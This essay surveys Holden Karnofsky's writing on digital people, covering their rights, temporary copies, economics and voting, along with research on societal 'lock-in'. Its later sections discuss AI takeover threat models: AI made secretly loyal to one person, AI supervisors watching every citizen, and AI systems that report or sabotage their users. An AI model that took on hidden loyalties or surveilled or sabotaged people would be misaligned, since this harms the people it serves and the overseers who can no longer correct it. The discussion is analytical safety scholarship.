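Karnofsky contrasts this with a world where whoever owns a server can run anything on it. People might make copies of themselves to experiment on or force to work. They might also publish a copy, and anyone with a server could then duplicate and abuse it.

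Several American states have moved to rule out the first protection, at least for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws against AI personhood in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Tennessee's governor signed another in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Such laws could affect uploaded humans too. *H. B. No. 469*, a bill before the Ohio General Assembly, defines AI to include software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which is a fair description of a mind upload. If the bill passed, an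 Ohioan who uploaded might have no legal personhood.

Legal rights would also be hard to enforce, because an owner could imprison or copy someone inside a private computer without anyone else knowing. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that society would need to monitor private hardware. It suggests using a digital inspector, which has no equivalent on Karnofsky's list. The inspector would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that owners could check what it did.

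### A copy that lasts one day

The guarantee of a long life allows temporary copies that stop after a day, because Karnofsky says digital people must be able to live that long "if they want to". A copy made to help with a report could agree to stop that evening, but it would have to be free to change its mind. If it did, the 40-year-old who made it might have to buy it 60 years of running time.

Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a copy who has second thoughts. You have a deadline at work, so you order a temporary copy of yourself, only half listening to the explanation. The next morning you wake in a hotel room and find you are the copy. On a video call, your original asks you to write half the report. Afterwards you can have dinner with your favourite people, go to sleep and stop existing, while the original carries on your life. If you refused,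 you would only miss the dinner, because you would still stop existing that night.

When you keep refusing, the original offers better terms. You can do the work and retire to a community of slow-running copies, or you can stay at full speed as a kind of identical twin. If you choose to be a twin, neither of you may make a temporary copy again.

The original's first offer would break the FAQ's rules, because the copy has its own right to go on living, which the original can't sign away the day before. Karnofsky wrote the scene to address the hardest case, where retirement isn't available at first, and says the company should ideally require a consultation beforehand. To comply with the FAQ, the company would have to tell the copy from the start that it could refuse and live.

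The guarantee counts calendar years, so an owner could meet it by running a retired copy so slowly that it experiences very little time. At a thousandth of normal speed, 60 years would feel like about three weeks. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that the benefit of a longer life should be measured by the time someone experiences. Guaranteeing 60 experienced years would solve the problem, but it would also remove most of the saving from running retired copies slowly.

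Karnofsky thinks many people would accept being temporary copies, partly because of his own view of identity. In *What counts as death?*, he says he believes that in an important sense a new person replaces him every moment, and that memory creates the illusion that he continues through time. He takes the basic idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He still cares about his future selves, much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality and will continue his relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. A temporary copy who shared this view would lose one day of memories by stopping, and the original would carry on everything else the copy cared about.

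In the FAQ, Karnofsky answers the question of whether a digital copy of him would *be* him with "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much," because digital people would change the world either way. Most of his predictions don't depend on whether people identify with their copies, but temporary copies have to cooperate when it is time to stop. A copy who thought, like most philosophers in the 2020 survey, that uploading means death might well refuse.

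Karnofsky suggests other reasons a copy might cooperate, such as sharing the original's goal or looking forward to a pleasant retirement. People could also predict what a copy would do by examining their own attitude before being copied, since the copy would start in the same state of mind.

The longer a copy lived, the more it would have to lose. Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* suggests that whether an imperfectly restored AI counts as the same person is a matter of degree. A copy would differ very little from its original after a day of work, but after ten years it might have a spouse and friends the original had never met.

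### When the contract runs out

In Karnofsky's scenario, owners may stop running digital people when their contracts expire. Digital people can work to pay for more time, but copying could make that difficult. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if companies kept producing digital workers for as long as it was profitable, wages could fall until they barely covered the cost of running one. Owners would then have a reason to erase older minds and use the hardware for more productive ones.

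A healthy digital person could therefore die because a newer worker had made them unprofitable. Storing a paused person as a file would cost far less than running them, and they could resume when someone was able to pay. But the FAQ's protections don't include a right to be stored or to move to a cheaper server.

Consent is a weak protection in such a market. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could make enough copies to form "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted workers like that. Duplicating only the most successful temporary copy could have this effect unintentionally. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that researchers would soon edit digital workers so they could work around the clock and never suffer. Karnofsky guessed that such editing would become possible fairly soon after simulation.

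### Votes and resources

Karnofsky expects digital people to outnumber biological humans, perhaps quickly, and to become the dominant political and military force. If the two groups stay on good terms, he expects biological humans to have extremely advanced medicine and indefinitely long lives. He doesn't explain how elections would work.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves freely, the candidate whose supporters could afford the most copies might win. One remedy would be to make people split their voting power with their copies. Governments could also limit reproduction with quotas, or require anyone creating a digital mind to set aside enough money to meet its needs.

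Like that deposit, Karnofsky's prepaid contract would discourage people from making copies they couldn't support, but it wouldn't stop a billionaire from paying for enough copies to swing an election. Requiring copies to share one vote would prevent this, but it conflicts with his rule that copies have full rights. Two copies who had lived apart for 30 years might disagree about everything, yet each would have only half a vote. Bostrom and Shulman accept that practical reasons can sometimes justify unequal legal treatment of beings with the same moral status.

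Welfare payments raise a similar problem. If every digital person received the same basic income as a biological human, rapid copying could push the payment below what a biological human needs to survive. Giving money to whoever would benefit most from it wouldn't help biological humans either, because digital people would be cheaper to support. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

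They suggest a compromise in which humans receive 0.01 per cent of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that benefit more from resources than humans do. They argue that humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the total would be so large. The total would have to grow to 10,000 times the size of today's economy for the human share to equal all of today's economy. The harder problem is making the arrangement last once humans are a tiny minority. Among other things, they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it, though they ask whether it would be wrong to design people's preferences this way.

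The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* inspired much of Karnofsky's companion essay, objects far more strongly to controlling digital minds. To him, keeping them servile and stopping their cultures from diverging from ours looks a lot like slavery. He would let people create digital minds wherever it was profitable and leave those minds free to choose their own jobs and ways of life. He also thinks human culture is drifting into dysfunction, and competition among vast numbers of digital minds could correct this by favouring cultures that work. Bostrom and Shulman trust competition less, because it rewards whatever reproduces fastest in the short run.

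Karnofsky's rules give digital people much of the freedom Hanson wants, including the right to form their own states. But requiring a prepaid contract makes copies more expensive. If this doubled their price in the Duplicator example, first-year growth would fall from 15.5 to 10.3 per cent. A country without the rule would grow faster and soon have more digital people, and none of them would have the guarantee.

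## Could a society of digital people be made permanent?

A country that dropped its protections for digital people might also be able to stop anyone from restoring them. In the companion essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argues that communities of digital people could be much more stable than any society today. Digital people would not have to age or die, and their surroundings would not have to deteriorate as long as the server kept running. He calls this stability "lock-in", meaning that important features of a society, such as who rules or which ideology dominates, stay fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years.

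### How a ruler could block change

Karnofsky gives an example that runs roughly as follows:

1. A community of digital people forms its own government, either by overpowering its original government or with that government's consent.
2. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals basic human rights.
3. Its leader reprograms the virtual environment that all the citizens live in, through the source code or by sending robots to alter the server.
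4. From then on, if anything is about to change who is in power, the software blocks the action or resets the environment to an earlier state.
5. Someone outside could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of space settlement it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

The FAQ's rules would forbid the third step, because nobody may significantly change an environment without its residents' consent. The government would therefore have to repeal those rules first.

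Karnofsky doesn't mention that citizens reset to a time before a rebellion would probably rebel again, because they would return with the same grievances and plans. Unless the ruler also changed something, such as removing the ringleader, the society might live through the same few years repeatedly without knowing it.

The software would also need to recognise a change in who rules. A leader could keep the title while ministers made all the decisions. Writing a test for whether an ideology had changed would be even harder.

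A society could also program its environment to protect people, so that no dictator ever gained power or certain rights always applied. Karnofsky thinks that a civilisation that had become fair, prosperous and committed to freedom could stay that way for a very long time. But it would have to get the details right first. For example, making the FAQ's guarantee of a long life permanent would also lock in the loophole that lets owners run people extremely slowly.

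In *Weak point in "most important century"* (November 2021), Karnofsky calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default". Whoever controls a virtual environment has almost unlimited control over the people in it. A society that used lock-in hastily could also leave a vast population of people as conscious as we are in a dysfunctional or dystopian world.

### Why societies have changed so far

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep things as they were forever. In the follow-up, Karnofsky lists five reasons they couldn't, and he thinks technology might remove all of them.

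| Source of change | Effect so far | How technology might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Much changes each time a ruler hands over power | Digital people need not age or die |
| Generational turnover | New generations bring new values | A population that never dies and has filled its territory might hardly change |
| Chaos | Governments can monitor and control only some of what happens | A server owner could monitor everything, and rulers could copy themselves to enforce their orders |
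| Natural events | Changes in climate and shortages disrupt societies | Digital people need few resources, and better technology could prevent most disruption |
| The search for improvement | Elected governments try to make people's lives better | Once little remained to improve, a government might prefer to keep things as they were |

Evidence about the first of these is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible because many dictators lose power long before they would die of old age, so an immortal ruler would gain little without also preventing coups.

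Finnveden and his co-authors add a source of change missing from Karnofsky's list. New technologies can favour some values over others, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. They expect this to stop once people have invented all the major technologies, or perhaps earlier if one group is so dominant that no invention could help its rivals overtake it.

Karnofsky argues that even if a government able to lock in its society chose not to, a free society would keep having new chances to change its mind, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could settle the matter indefinitely. If the chance of lock-in were 1 per cent per century, it would reach 63 per cent over 10,000 years and near certainty over 100,000. Digital people running a thousand times faster than biological humans would experience 10,000 years in a decade.

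But the chance of lock-in need not stay constant. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the total would never reach 2 per cent. Finnveden and his co-authors make the good point that a society in which lock-in had become permanently unlikely would already have made at least one of its features stable. People who wanted to keep the future open might therefore need to make something like a ban on lock-in permanent.

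### Would competition keep societies changing?

A government with complete control over its own people could still face attack from outside. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove this source of change. Robin Hanson based his criticism on it in an exchange on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson argued that the population would expand until almost everyone alive had to spend nearly their whole existence working just to survive. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a similar world, where most emulated minds are temporary copies and wages are close to subsistence.

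A government could prevent this within its own borders by limiting how many copies people made, but a neighbour with no limit would outgrow it, so it could keep the policy only if it was safe from attack. Karnofsky gives three reasons why it might be:

- The first country or company to develop PASTA, Karnofsky's research-automating AI, could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries. It might then take control of the whole Earth, and there is no sign of intelligent life elsewhere to challenge it.
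- The major powers might see this coming and agree to divide up the galaxy, promising never to enter one another's territory.
- Space settlements might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

An early lead might not be decisive. In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky was confident that automating AI research would speed up progress, but gave only even odds that it would produce vastly superhuman AI within a year. If progress were slower, a rival a few months behind might still be a serious threat.

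A treaty would depend on enforcement. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest, speculatively, that rivals could jointly design AI systems to represent their compromise and give those systems enough military power to uphold it. Each side would need to be sure the other had not made the systems secretly loyal to itself.

Outsiders can also influence a society without attacking it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A ruler who controlled a virtual environment could keep out news from abroad, but to defend himself he would still need to know if a neighbour was building better weapons.

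### Three possible futures

Karnofsky leaves open whether competition would last, and divides the possibilities into three. In "full discretionary lock-in", governments fix whatever features of their societies they choose. In "predictable competitive dynamics", military competition continues, and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings end up filling most of the galaxy. In "true dynamism", the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

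Karnofsky puts Hanson's world in the second category because its long-run outcome would also be predictable. He argues that if any of the three could happen and this century decides which, this could be the most important century even if the result is true dynamism, because people would have prevented the other two.

This answer works only if people have a choice. In Karnofsky's account, Hanson comes close to saying that competition makes constant work inevitable. If it does, this century wouldn't decide between the three futures, however predictable the outcome was. Finnveden and his co-authors make the same distinction when they say that a future where Darwinian pressure drives all intelligent life towards maximum reproduction is basically determined already. Karnofsky therefore needs at least one of his three replies to have a real chance of succeeding.

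### Preserving a goal for millions of years

When he wrote about lock-in in 2021, Karnofsky had no detailed technical report to rely on and linked instead to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel then wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They make three claims about a world that has it:

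1. People could preserve highly detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions run by AGI that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves required them to stop.
3. An institution of this kind could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the leading economic and military powers backed it and gave it the means to defend itself.

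The first claim depends on digital error correction, which means keeping several copies of information so that any change can be detected and reversed. In the simplest version, a computer compares the copies and uses the value that the majority share. Suppose each copy of a single bit has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping between checks. The majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in 3 million with seven. Storing copies in different places also protects them against local disasters such as earthquakes.

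Computers can protect their calculations in a similar way, by doing each part several times and using the most common answer. If the original calculation has *w* operations, the protected version needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Increasing the original calculation from a billion operations to a billion billion therefore only doubles the extra work per operation.

Stored minds could let an institution recognise when its ideology has changed. The Bible's writers left too little information for anyone to find out what they would think of a new technology. An institution could instead preserve a whole mind, either an emulated human or an AI that had studied the founders' values, and ask for its judgement in difficult cases.

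Error correction can't stop a mind from changing its views as it learns, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. Since the order of the arguments might affect the answer, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them compare conclusions. AI systems doing routine work could return to a tested state at frequent intervals, and less experienced copies could supervise those that have to keep learning.

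A sufficiently cautious institution could also ban any line of thought that tended to change minds, even if this ended progress in philosophy. An extreme one could halt all technological progress, though it might then be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

These methods suit specially designed AI better than they suit digital people. Finnveden and his co-authors say that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. They also point out that copies of one person could come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. This is a problem for Karnofsky's suggestion that rulers could copy themselves to enforce their orders. A dictator's copies would share his ambition as well as his politics, so any of them might want to rule in his place.

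### The assumption of a dominant institution

The third claim assumes that the institution begins with no serious military or economic rival, which excludes Hanson's objection from the start. The institution would still have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival, or leaving for parts of space beyond its control. At worst, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year per person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between $292 and $14,600 per person.

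Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the intended goals. They think this would be easier for a dominant institution, which could use only human-level AI and forbid more capable but less reliable systems. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

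They argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, and say much less about whether it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its own founders couldn't later change. But they think stability could arrive gradually, without anyone planning for a million years. Leaders who wanted to survive a period of very rapid change might first try to secure the next few decades, then find that extending this to centuries would take little more effort.

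### Karnofsky's later worry about a human takeover

Karnofsky still takes lock-in seriously. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a head of state who uses AI to take over the world and then creates "digital versions of themselves that supervise everyone forever". He guessed that a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover, though maybe not by much, and that it would probably be worse, because humans seem more likely to want others to suffer.

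This threat could arrive much sooner than the one in the companion essay, where digital people have usually spread through space before a ruler is secure from outsiders. It could begin with an existing government and AI that can do research or fight. Today a dictator needs help from many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan. Karnofsky worries that someone at an AI company, or a hacker, could make AI secretly loyal to one person, and that the military might later depend on it.

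He suggested that AI companies keep a full record of how they train their models and require several people to approve any change, even one the chief executive wants. AI systems could also refuse to help with an attempt to seize power. He was wary of having them report or sabotage their users, because they would sometimes accuse innocent people. These measures would have to work before a takeover, since a ruler who had already taken power could remove them.

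### The "most important century" without lock-in

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives two senses in which this could be the most important century. The first is that humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events, so this is our last chance to shape that transition. The second, the only one that requires lock-in, is that digital people, AI or whatever else replaces us will create stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

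Karnofsky admits that his original discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and "not super thorough". He considers this weakness less important than the doubt about whether advanced AI would change the world very quickly or very much. He thinks the series would be right to draw attention to badly neglected issues even if lock-in were impossible, and he cares more about that than about whether its title is accurate.

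The first sense still holds, but it gives people less reason to think their choices now will affect the distant future. A good or bad start would still matter enormously to everyone who lived through the transition. After that, its effects might fade as later societies replaced what this one had set up. Those living in the year 3000, few of whom might be human, could then have as much influence over the next billion years as we do.
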